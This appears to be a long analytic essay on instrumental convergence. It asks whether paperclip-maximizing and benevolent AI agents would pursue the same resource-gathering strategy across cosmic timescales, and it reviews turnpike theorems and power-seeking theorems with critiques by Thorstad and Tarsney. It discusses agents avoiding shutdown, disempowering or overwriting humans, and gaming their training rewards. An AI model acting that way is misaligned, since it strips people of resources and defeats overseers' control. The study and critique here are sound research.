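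Suppose an investor has 100 units of wealth, insists on having at least 50 at the end, and otherwise behaves as if e were 1. If the end is ten years away and the safe asset earns 1% a year, the investor must put 45 units in that asset to guarantee the minimum. If the end is 1,000 years away, 0.0024 units are enough. It can invest the rest exactly as an investor without a minimum would. Insuring against poverty is cheap when the end is far away, so the fear of poverty has almost no effect on the portfolio.

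If two investors' values of e still differ at high wealth, their best portfolios differ however long the horizon. In one case that Guasoni and colleagues solve, expected returns drift up and down over time, and the best share of wealth to hold in risky assets is always the current expected return divided by e. An investor with e = 1 therefore always holds twice as large a share as one with e = 2.

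Even very patient investors need not all choose the portfolio with the highest long-run growth rate, which is the portfolio for e = 1. As Ross (1999) points out, that portfolio is only one turnpike among many, since every constant level of risk aversion has its own. Some economists argued that choosing any other portfolio was irrational, but Ross reports Samuelson's objection that their argument establishes too little to support that conclusion. The fastest-growing portfolio will almost certainly end up ahead, but an investor with e = 2 cares a great deal about the small chance that it ends up far behind.

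Some differences disappear when one agent has several goals. Guasoni and colleagues consider a fund manager who invests for people with different attitudes to risk and maximizes a weighted sum of their welfare. Over a long horizon, the manager invests as the least risk-averse person would want, whatever the weights, provided none is zero. The same should hold for an agent with a mixed final goal. If it gives 99.9% of the weight to a goal with e = 2 and 0.1% to a goal with e = 1, then once its wealth has grown a thousandfold, an extra unit of wealth adds more value through the minor goal than through the major one. Once its wealth has grown a millionfold, its overall e is about 1.001.

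Whether convergence is fast enough to matter depends on the investor. Dybvig, Rogers and Back object in *Portfolio turnpikes* that it often takes too long to be relevant. Yamamichi finds in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models* that convergence is typically exponential, at a rate that depends on market growth and on how quickly the investor's tastes approach their high-wealth form. With a constant safe return of 1% a year, the difference between two portfolios takes about 460 years to shrink a hundredfold, even in the fastest case of his theorem. The result is therefore nearly useless for a pension fund, but 460 years is a small part of a million-year plan.

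Differences in risk attitude can therefore make the two imaginary agents act differently during accumulation, even if neither spends anything until the end. Suppose a new method of expansion has a 60% chance of doubling everything an agent owns and a 40% chance of halving it. A paperclip maker with e = 0 accepts, and so does a benefactor that values each further life as much as the first. A benefactor with e = 2 refuses. The agents differ this sharply only over risks that affect everything they own at once. If a million probes each face the same odds independently, the total result is nearly certain, and all three agents would send them.

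An observer who saw many such choices could estimate e, which is a fact about an agent's final goal. But the observer couldn't tell from e what the goal is about, so the paperclip maker and the benefactor with e = 0 would still look the same.

### Which assumptions matter

Both families of theorems assume that the agent knows the technology or the odds, that no rival interferes, and that nothing before the end date has value for its own sake. Radner also makes the especially restrictive assumption that the agent's preferences over final stocks scale up in proportion. A goal of exactly a million paperclips violates this assumption because the agent has no use for twice as many. Under these conditions, the theorems apply to each goal separately, whereas theorems on power-seeking concern how many goals favour a given action.

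The assumption about technology is the easiest to relax. In *Turnpike Theory*, McKenzie (1976) allows the model to change over time and doesn't require a path of balanced growth, and best paths can still approach one another. In Panek's economy, technology changes with investment and approaches a limit. McKenzie still assumes no uncertainty, and an agent that has to guess how technology will develop may guess wrongly. But such errors would separate agents with different beliefs rather than different goals. Two paperclip makers that disagreed about how often probes fail might build very different fleets, while a paperclip maker and a benefactor with the same estimates and the same e might build identical ones.

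The assumption that nothing has value along the way matters much more. Economists have also proved turnpike theorems for planners who care about consumption in every year. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* illustrates the version with one kind of capital, in which a longer plan brings the best path closer to the path for an endless plan. If growth has a ceiling and the planner doesn't discount the future, this turnpike is the capital stock that sustains the most valuable yearly consumption, so it depends on what the planner values. A paperclip maker that counted each year's paperclips would build up the stock best suited to making them, and a benefactor that counted each year of happy life would build up a different one, so their paths would have different long middles.

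In a related criticism of the portfolio theorems, Dybvig and colleagues find no convergence when investors also consume. Intuitively, an investor that spends early does so while its wealth is still modest, at levels where investors' tastes may differ. The main theorems for planners who discount the future and have many kinds of capital also require patience, with a discount rate close to zero. With enough impatience, the best path can cycle or even move chaotically.

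The shared mix depends partly on the assumption that there are no rivals. Von Neumann's fastest-growing mix includes walls or weapons only if they help with production, so an agent that expected an attack would have to choose a different mix. His model also lets every stock grow without limit because it leaves out natural resources. A real agent could follow the fastest-growing mix only until it ran short of some material or source of energy that it couldn't produce.

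## How long accumulation could last in the physical universe

An expanding agent would probably run short of sunlight first. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how quickly automated machines could take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. The calculation starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power mining machines, the metal becomes more collectors in orbit, and these send back energy for more mining. Each cycle takes five years and is larger than the last. On these assumptions, the machines use up Mercury in 31 years and remove most of it in the final four. By then the collectors surround the Sun, and building more wouldn't increase the Sun's output.

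Steady doubling, as in the machine model, could therefore last for decades in one solar system, but not for a million years. To keep growing after that, the agent has to reach other stars, and it can't travel faster than light.

### Growth with the cube of time

Suppose the agent's probes travel outward in every direction at a fixed speed and matter is spread evenly through space. After t years, they have reached a sphere whose radius is proportional to t and whose volume is proportional to t³. The yearly growth rate of t³ is 3/t, so the agent's resources grow by 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years, and three parts in a million after a million years.

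Now take an agent whose returns don't diminish (e = 0), and assume for the moment that it must put everything it has into either expanding or spending. Like the machine builder without a deadline, it should switch when its growth rate has fallen to its discount rate d, which also saves it from never spending. Here that happens when 3/t equals d, or

t = 3/d

An agent with a discount rate of one in a million per year expands for 3 million years before it switches to spending its resources, and an agent with a rate of one in a billion expands for 3 billion. The date of the switch doesn't depend on the agent's final goal or the speed of its probes. An agent that expands at a tenth of the speed gathers a thousandth as much, but it switches in the same year.

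Taylor's figure of millions of years therefore requires a discount rate of about one in a million a year or less. The 0.1% used in earlier examples would give only 3,000 years. A rate of one in a million is hard to achieve because it includes the yearly risk of losing everything. If the rate consists entirely of that risk, the agent has only a 5% chance of surviving until the switch to spending. Reducing the risk doesn't improve this chance, because the agent then waits longer to switch.

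Matter is clumped, which can greatly shorten how long an agent should accumulate. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives 300 million light years as the scale above which cosmologists often treat matter as evenly distributed. On smaller scales, the cube rule can fail badly. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, and the next large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away. An agent travelling at nearly the speed of light could fill the Milky Way in under 100,000 years, but would then find only dwarf galaxies for more than two million years. At a discount rate of one in a million per year, Andromeda would have to increase the agent's stock more than tenfold to justify the wait, but it would perhaps only double or triple it. This agent should therefore switch to spending after roughly 100,000 years instead of 3 million.

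On the largest scales, the expansion of space limits growth. Ord assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which this expansion keeps accelerating. Even light leaving Earth today could then reach only the galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years, of which there are about 20 billion. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same limit, at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light). According to Ord, an agent that travels at a constant fraction of light speed gets to half of the galaxies within its reach in 30 billion years and to 99% of them in 100 billion.

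The next table combines his figures with the switching rule.

| Discount rate per year | Switch if space did not expand | Switch with accelerating expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion years | 2.7 billion years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion years | 17 billion years |
| 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion years | 50 billion years |
| 1 in a trillion | 3,000 billion years | 89 billion years |

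Towards the bottom of the table, an agent that is ten times as patient accumulates for only about 40 billion years longer. After about 150 billion years, even an agent that doesn't discount at all has nothing more to gain from expanding. Ord estimates that by then no signal could travel from the Local Group, the cluster of 55 galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to any other group. He warns that a very different kind of dark energy (the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion) would change these limits, though moderate departures from the standard model would leave them roughly the same.

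### Frontier and interior

Across interstellar distances, the agent mostly doesn't have to choose between expanding and spending, although all of these dates rest on the assumption that it does. If the frontier is a million light years from the Sun and moving outward as fast as the agent's probes can travel, metal shipped from the Sun now will never catch up with it. The Sun's resources can no longer speed up the expansion, so keeping them in reserve has no benefit, and an agent with e = 0 and any positive discount rate should spend them immediately.

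The same applies to every star the frontier has passed. If each newly reached star spends 31 years building its own swarm before it launches more probes, the stars still used for expansion lie in a shell about 31 light years thick. When the frontier is a million light years out, that shell holds about 0.01% of the volume the agent controls. The agent can use the other 99.99% for its final goal, whether that involves paperclips or people. The machine model had no such division because all its machines were in one place, where each could help build the next.

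How soon the interior becomes free depends on how much energy it takes to launch the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated the energy needed to send self-copying machines from the Sun to every galaxy within reach. They considered a payload of 30 grams, loosely based on what an acorn can do, and one of 500 tonnes, based on a cautious design from 1980. The last two columns of the table show how long the launches would take if they used the Dyson swarm's entire output.

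| How the probe brakes | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500 t payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

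The figures include spares in case probes collide with dust, for a total of two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at 99% of the speed of light. Even the option that uses the most energy would take only about two millionths of the Sun's remaining energy. Material is no constraint either, since the whole fusion fleet with the small payload would weigh about 23 billion tonnes, less than a ten-billionth of Mercury's mass.

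Nobody has built anything like these machines, and Armstrong and Sandberg regard the density of intergalactic dust and the efficiency of the rockets as their weakest assumptions. They write that if large dust grains were ten times as common, getting beyond the Local Group would become difficult. But even if their numbers were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the Sun would still have used less than 1% of its remaining energy.

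Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a long flight through empty space takes little more energy than a short one, so two or three rounds of launches would be enough to reach every star the agent can ever reach. Earlier writers had imagined short hops from star to star, with each colony gathering fuel for the next. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the launches powered by the Sun would be finished within hours or, with the heavy payload, within about 11,000 years.

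Once the probes have left, the paperclip maker has no expansion-related reason to postpone making paperclips from the planets, and the friendly AI has none to postpone filling them with people. Each would be spending resources at home while still saving them at the frontier, so anyone in the solar system could tell the two apart fairly soon, even though their frontiers would go on looking alike for billions of years. This is a serious objection to the claim that the goal stays hidden for millions of years, and to Taylor's account, in which the two agents disagree only about luxuries in the distant future.

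The claim fails even with diminishing returns. An agent with e = 1 and a discount rate of one in a million would spread its resource use over time, but it would still use up at least a millionth of its interior each year, or about 250,000 stars in the Milky Way.

Knowledge is a partial exception, because a radio message can overtake a probe. If the probes travel at 80% of light speed, a better design transmitted 1,000 years after their launch reaches them 4,000 years later. Research in the interior can therefore still help the frontier, and both agents would want some of it. But research seems unlikely to usefully occupy whole galaxies for millions of years. The interior might also have to deter rival civilizations. Some of its resources, such as sunlight, are lost if nobody collects them as they arrive, so a collector that would otherwise stand idle might as well power a paperclip factory.

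An agent that could extract energy from matter directly would care less about lost sunlight. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. Such an agent could let the stars burn and still have nearly all of its fuel, though it would need some reason to save that fuel.

### What delay costs

There may be a better case for a long shared phase before the probes leave. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, which is only about one part in 5 billion of what a traveller from Earth could reach.

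The second column gives Ord's estimates of the losses from longer delays. The third column shows how much faster the probes would have to be to make up for them.

| Delay before departure | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Extra speed needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.007% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 0.7% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 8% |
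| 10 billion years | 80% | 71% |

Ord concludes that it would be worth waiting a year to make the spacecraft faster, the launch safer or the eventual use of each galaxy better by even one part in 5 billion. A third of that improvement is enough for speed, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. The agents could therefore spend a very long time on research and testing, and they would do much the same work because both want fast and reliable spacecraft.

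The prospect of faster probes also justifies only a limited delay. An agent whose probes already travel at 99% of light speed could add at most about 3% to its reachable volume by going faster, which would justify waiting at most about 150 million years. Waiting also helps only while research keeps producing improvements, and Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, assume that a little over a million years of technological development would be enough to reach whatever limits physics sets. An agent that discounts the future has less reason to wait. At a discount rate of one in a billion per year, it loses five times as much value from a year's delay through discounting as through galaxies moving out of reach.

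During a long period of preparation, the agent could also make paperclips from everything in its own solar system that it doesn't need for laboratories, energy or the fleet.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues proposed the aestivation hypothesis to explain why astronomers see no signs of alien civilizations. The hypothesis, named after the summer sleep of some animals, is that old civilizations have already spread widely and are now waiting for the universe to cool. If waiting is advantageous, the agent also has a reason to save the resources in the interior of its territory.

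The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. A computer can in theory do most of its work without erasing anything, but it has to erase bits when it corrects errors or clears memory for reuse. This minimum is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. For a computer in deep space, the surroundings are the cosmic background radiation, now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. That temperature falls as space expands and will reach a floor of roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees in about 1.4 trillion years.

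A joule saved until the far future would erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used today. By this estimate, the Earth's mass alone could power more computation then than the whole observable universe could now. So an agent that wants as much computation as possible, perhaps to simulate as many happy lives as possible, should expand first and then leave nearly all its resources unused for more than a trillion years.

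The floor gives the agent a date on which to stop waiting. Sandberg and colleagues point out that without it, the agent might postpone its "splurge" indefinitely. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman (2000) reach a related conclusion, arguing that no civilization can last forever in a universe whose expansion accelerates like this.

The multiplier of 10³⁰ is an upper limit, and the achievable figure is probably much lower. Near the temperature floor, the computer would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that the agent might reasonably start computing much earlier, after around 270 billion years, when the background reaches 10⁻⁸ kelvin and quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. At that temperature, a joule can erase about 270 million times as many bits as it can today. Ord doubts that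 anyone could build hardware that works reliably near the floor.

Waiting for the universe to cool also requires far more patience than expanding does. Lengths in space will eventually double every 12 billion years and the temperature will halve in the same time, so saved energy will gain about six parts in 100 billion a year in computing value. An agent with a discount rate of one part in a billion a year would expand for nearly 3 billion years, but it would never wait for the cooling, because its discount rate is about 17 times the return.

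Sandberg and colleagues reply that such an agent might measure time by its own experience. If it switches itself off, a trillion years pass in an instant for it, so it has no reason to be impatient. Accidents can still destroy it while it is off, but Sandberg and colleagues expect a mature civilization to have reduced its risks to a minimum. They cite earlier work showing that a system that slowly adds backup copies can have a positive chance of lasting forever.

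Backups wouldn't protect against the end of the universe. Page, in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?*, argues that space is more likely than not to decay within 19 billion years, because otherwise random fluctuations would produce so many observers that ordinary ones like us would be extremely atypical. On his argument, the rate of decay has to exceed the rate at which the volume of space grows, which is three times the rate at which the energy needed per computation falls. Any agent that waited for the universe to cool should then expect to lose more than it gained. The argument is highly speculative, because it depends on how one counts observers in a universe that may be infinite, but it illustrates how even a small yearly risk can make waiting irrational.

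The cold also doesn't help every goal equally. Matter limits the number of iron paperclips more than energy does, since fusing light elements into iron releases energy. A paperclip maker might therefore start turning its interior into paperclips at once, while a benefactor that wanted simulated lives saved its own for a trillion years, which would make their goals easy to distinguish.

### Other places to put the heat

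Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that even an agent that wants only computation has no reason to wait yet. They say Sandberg and colleagues tacitly assumed that the computer must release its waste heat into the background radiation, when today's universe has many other places to put it.

An engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasure of bits and put the resulting disorder into the colder body. An agent can keep erasing bits this way until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the bodies are from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the sky. Bennett and colleagues describe the exchange rate as one bit of order for one bit of error. The rate will be the same in a trillion years, so the agent gains nothing by waiting.

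Waiting begins to pay only after the agent has brought all its matter to a single temperature. It can then run an engine between that matter and the colder sky. If the matter is x times as hot as the sky, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

x − 1 − ln x

At x = 10 this is 6.7, and at x = 100 it is 94.4. An agent that runs the engine at x = 10 cools its matter to the temperature of the sky. It can run the engine again each time the sky gets a little colder, but the yield of each round shrinks with the square of the temperature drop. If it uses every tiny drop, the later rounds together add almost nothing, so at this stage the patient agent does far better.

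The agent could delay even this stage by building a large insulated container, trapping some of the background radiation inside and using that as another place to put its heat. Bennett and colleagues conclude that it can keep doing this as long as there is unclaimed matter within reach. They add that their model, like the original argument, treats the background radiation as an unlimited store for heat, and that a more realistic treatment might undermine both.

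If their reply is right, it strengthens the case for early expansion, because even cold, inert matter is useful for containers. This gives the two agents one more reason to behave alike at the frontier. In the interior, an agent is free to spend from the beginning, provided it keeps the waste heat in its own stores. The remaining reason to wait applies only to an agent that has taken all the matter it can reach and then used up nearly all the order in it. On Ord's figures, gathering that matter would take around 100 billion years. By the time the agent had a reason to wait, it would have been spending for most of its history, and its long sleep would come between the main period of spending and a final one.

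## Which final goals lead to the shared strategy

The argument is less general than the examples of the paperclip maker and the benefactor suggest. Both have goals that call for maximizing something over the long term, by whatever means work. Many goals aren't like that. An agent with one of these other goals either never adopts the shared strategy or follows it with a visible exception, so an observer could often identify the goal long before the agent had spent much.

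### Goals that break the pattern

Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible within two years and cares nothing about later ones. If its stock of machines can grow by 10% a year, then under the switching rule it should stop building machines ten years before the deadline. The deadline is only two years away, so it makes paperclips from the first day, and anyone who visits its factory can see what it wants. But whether a deadline is near depends on how fast the agent can grow. If its machines doubled every month, it would only build machines for more than 22 months, then switch to paperclips about six weeks before the deadline.

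An agent that wants exactly a million paperclips needs only a small workshop and about a tonne of wire. Stopping there distinguishes it from a far-sighted maximizer, which wouldn't leave nearby sunlight and metal unused. But most goals that sound modest still give an agent reasons to acquire more resources. Arbital describes an agent that wants only to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. It could always improve its chances a little by using the mass of one more star to fortify the button and store energy for repairs. The paperclip agent also has a use for more resources if it maximizes the probability that it has a million, because it can always count them again with a better counting machine.

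An agent with a modest goal acts modestly only if it also accepts a good chance of success instead of seeking the highest one, or counts its own side effects against a plan. The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent might "satisfice", meaning that it carries out any plan above some threshold of expected value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, doubt that this would be safe, because building a powerful maximizer to do the work is one plan that easily exceeds the threshold.

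Goals about one particular thing are a different exception. Arbital points out that someone who values a certain oak tree won't cut it down for wood, even if doing so would serve many other goals. An agent devoted to that tree might still gather resources across the galaxy to defend it, but it has to preserve the tree's soil, water and sunlight from the start. If it built a Dyson swarm with a gap to let light reach the tree's hillside, the gap would reveal its goal within decades. An agent devoted to one living person also has a deadline, unless it can greatly extend her life.

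Other goals are about how things happen. An agent that wants to make paperclips without using any superconductors (another of Arbital's examples) would gather resources with ordinary cables and accept the losses. An agent that wanted to bend every paperclip by hand would be even easier to recognize. The turnpike theorems exclude such goals because they assume that nothing before the end date has value for its own sake. If a goal can concern the whole course of events, then any behaviour is the best plan for some goal, even sitting still for a billion years.

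Finally, an agent may want paperclips but refuse to do certain things to get them. If it never takes what belongs to someone else, its behavior first differs from an ordinary paperclip maker's when it buys metal that it could have seized. Among unclaimed asteroids the two would behave alike, because a prohibition changes what an agent does only where the forbidden act would get it more paperclips. If the prohibition isn't absolute, the agent will still steal when the gain is large enough. For example, an agent that treats each theft as equivalent to losing 1,000 paperclips will steal anything that brings it 1,001.

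### Drawing on regions the agent doesn't care about

Examples like these can't show how common the exceptions are. Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to prove that the incentive to gather resources holds for a wide range of goals. They model the universe as a set of regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region and decides which of its resources to commit there. Actions can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score.

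The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, because they take energy to make but later generate more than that. Suppose an agent is nearly indifferent to a region, scoring the region's best state at most 10 points above its worst. If a cheap lunch there would let the agent score over 10 points more elsewhere than it could without resources from the region, then every best plan includes at least one resource-producing action in the region.

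There is a maximum score that a plan can reach elsewhere without taking resources from the region. The plan with the cheap lunch beats that maximum by more than 10 points and loses at most 10 in the region, so its total score is higher than that of any plan that takes nothing from the region.

The theorem guarantees only one such action, but a toy example called the Bit Universe shows how much an agent may take. Each region is a row of places, and each place contains 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns that place into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may care more about some regions than others.

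Suppose people live in a region that reads 0101 and like it that way, and an empty region next door reads 0000. The people lose 0101 under either of two goals the agent might have. If the agent cares only about the empty region, it burns all four inhabited places and uses the energy to turn the empty region into 1111. If it cares twice as much about the inhabited region as about the empty one, it burns places in the empty region and turns the inhabited one into 1111.

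Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent with no interest in people would leave them alone only if taking their resources used up more than it gained. They think this is unlikely on Earth, where each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and the living matter on it holds roughly ten times that much energy. The agent would not spare the Earth because there were richer supplies elsewhere, since it could take both. It would trade with people only as long as it gained more by trading than by taking what they had.

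The model covers some of the exceptions better than others. It represents a goal about one place as a region with a wide range of scores, and the theorem gives the amount of resources the agent would have to gain to sacrifice that region. If a small amount of resources satisfies a goal, more resources add no points, so the theorem's condition correctly fails. But the model has no deadline, and it scores only the final state, which excludes goals about how things happen and most prohibitions.

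In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts the result for indifferent agents but finds it unsurprising, since he himself cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He says that the behavior of agents that do care depends on how much weight they give each region. Designers could easily give the inhabited region a large weight, he argues, and resources would then flow into it.

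In the Bit Universe, putting more weight on the inhabited region seems not to be enough, since the agent that cares most about that region still overwrites it. Designers would have to make the agent value 0101. Thorstad lists other remedies, including absolute constraints on conduct and a ceiling on value. These would work in the model because the agent would no longer be an unlimited maximizer, so his objection concerns how easily designers could build such an agent and doesn't refute the theorem.

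### Counting goals by symmetry

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019, published in 2021) uses a more abstract model, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The paper defines the agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged across many possible reward functions and excluding the reward for its current state. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent has a power of 0.5 when it is stuck in one state forever, 0.67 when it can settle in whichever of two states it prefers, and 0.99 when it can choose from 99.

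A robot at a fork illustrates how to count goals. One path leads to shutdown, a state the robot can never leave. The other leads to a hallway, and from there the robot can settle in room A or room B. A very patient robot ignores the moment in the hallway and compares shutdown with the better room. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping its rewards for shutdown and room A produces one that makes room A best and therefore favours the hallway. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many favour the hallway as favour shutdown.

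Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking a reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. "Most" reward functions favour an action over an alternative if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of these reassigned versions favour the action as favour the alternative. An even split therefore meets the basic definition, but the paper also proves stronger results for cases where one action leaves strictly more options.

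Far-sightedness matters because the extra options lie beyond the next step. The table gives the results for all 24 ways of assigning rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to shutdown, the hallway and the two rooms.

| Weight of each step relative to the one before | Orders favouring the hallway | Orders favouring shutdown | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Just below 1 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

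A robot can either shut down or enter a hallway that leads to two rooms. If it cares only about the next step, it compares shutdown with the hallway, and the possible goals split evenly between them. If it is patient, it compares shutdown with the two rooms, so twice as many goals favour the hallway as favour shutdown. With a thousand rooms, only one in 1,001 preference orderings would rank shutdown first.

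Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold for any degree of patience, but only if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one. Their broadest theorem covers only agents that maximize average reward over an endless future. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of lasting situations, so they tend to avoid shutdown. The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules but replacing the score with arbitrary rewards. Under most reward functions, the player still does best by steering away from a ghost, because the player can reach thousands of lasting patterns of movement while alive and only one final screen after dying at that spot.

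The symmetry argument does not establish that agents with different goals accumulate resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to do so, and their broadest theorem describes where agents end up but not the steps they take to get there. Agents can also avoid shutdown without acting alike for long. For example, a robot that prefers room A and a robot that prefers room B both enter the hallway, then part at the next step. The turnpike theorems do establish a long shared path, but only for goals that meet demanding conditions. The symmetry argument covers many more goals, but it mainly shows that agents with those goals share a reason to avoid dead ends.

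The theorems also assume an agent that always acts optimally and can see the whole state of its world. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later relax the optimality assumption, noting that trained agents needn't be even approximately optimal. They consider decision procedures that include optimal choice, random choice and choices informed by learning, and find that many are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing the target changes what the agent steers towards. The symmetry argument then depends less on perfect planning, but it still works by counting possible targets.

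### When options can't be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a version of the claim that doesn't depend on rewards at each step. He considers an agent that chooses between branches of a decision tree and cares only about the final outcome. Anyone trying to predict its choices knows almost nothing about its goal, so they treat every outcome alike and consider every ranking of outcomes possible except indifference between all of them.

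For Tarsney, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities. If one branch offers every set of probabilities that another does, and some more, an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose the wider branch, though it might be indifferent. If the wider branch extends the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney argues that survival, free information and all-purpose resources come close to this, though the case for resources involves a good deal of idealization.

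But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then the ranking can fail. In an example based on Tarsney's proof, an agent chooses between two branches, each with the same ten possible outcomes. The first branch lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving 8.3% for each of the rest. The table gives the chance of a good outcome for two agents.

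| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine of the ten are good) | 100% | 91.7% |
| Hard to please (one of the ten is good) | 11.1% | 25% |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the power to prevent, while the hard-to-please agent prefers the power to promote, so nobody can say which branch offers more power without knowing something about the goal. Tarsney proves more generally that no complete ranking of situations, by power or anything else, can correctly predict which of two situations an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose.

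A benefactor content with almost any peaceful future might therefore put much more into security than a paperclip maker satisfied only by vast numbers of paperclips. The two could then behave differently while accumulating resources, as could agents with different attitudes to risk. A benefactor and a paperclip maker that were equally hard to please might make the same choice.

The ranking works better near the top. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position is better for pursuing its goal. Such power is unlikely in practice, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence should therefore predict more about an agent with a good chance of controlling almost everything than about one in a crowded world where seeking power is dangerous and rules out other things worth having, such as a quiet private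 life. The lone agent expanding through space is much closer to the first case.

Tarsney also considers agents that are averse to seeking power. If such aversions are possible, nobody can be certain that an agent will take any particular opportunity for power. But someone who knew nothing about the agent would have no reason to think an aversion more likely than an attraction, so agents might still seek power more often than not. That reasoning depends heavily on knowing nothing about the agent, and the people who build one usually know something about what they were trying to make it want.

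### Thorstad's case against the strong claim

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the existing theorems prove far less than people who worry about AI need. Power can be useful to many agents without those agents pursuing it, and it is a much stronger claim that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

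Thorstad's first criticism of Turner and colleagues is that avoiding shutdown is different from taking over. An agent that wanted to disempower humanity would have a reason to resist shutdown, but that doesn't show that it would want to disempower humanity. They use "power" to mean only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent might seek it to save whales or drink green tea. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

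He then replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the robot can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states in which the robot can settle and there are only two other rooms, then 1,000 of the 1,002 ways of choosing the best state put the robot in Dreamland. The same symmetry argument that implied the robot would avoid shutdown now implies that it would go to Dreamland.

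Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, engineers could remove the danger by building it. If agents would instead see that counting 12 sheep is much the same as counting 13, then the number of states is a poor guide to what they want, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

A defender could reply that most goals people would bother to describe treat all of Dreamland alike. A paperclip maker gets no paperclips there, regardless of how many sheep it counts. Arbital's definition of instrumental convergence takes a similar approach. It counts only goals with compact descriptions, which it defines as workable computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, and requires a majority of 90%. This definition rules out the Dreamland example, but using it means giving up the proof. Arbital leaves it to intuition, not calculation, whether a given strategy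 reaches 90%.

Thorstad's deepest objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on reshuffled versions of that goal. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not necessarily one he could easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the number of reshufflings that favor crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Learning how likely an agent is to have a certain goal requires studying how agents acquire their goals.

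Tarsney wrote partly in response to the 2024 version of Thorstad's argument, and he answers some of it. His results don't require step-by-step rewards or a special environment, and they address what an agent would give up for power as well as whether power is useful. But he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are random or nearly random, so he doesn't answer the objection about reshuffling.

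That objection undermines any use of the theorems to estimate how many real agents would behave like the paperclip maker and the benefactor. It doesn't affect the comparison between those two, because their goals are stipulated.

### Goals that come from training

People who expect trained systems to have goals that lead to the shared strategy usually start from the idea that such goals are the default. Arbital claims that most simply described goals give an agent a use for every available resource, unless someone deliberately gives it a limited task and a penalty for side effects. On this view, if that attempt fails, the agent goes back to gathering resources.

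Training does sometimes go wrong in ways that fit this picture. Thorstad himself describes a simulated agent that was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it ignored the chests and collected keys, a goal much like collecting paperclips.

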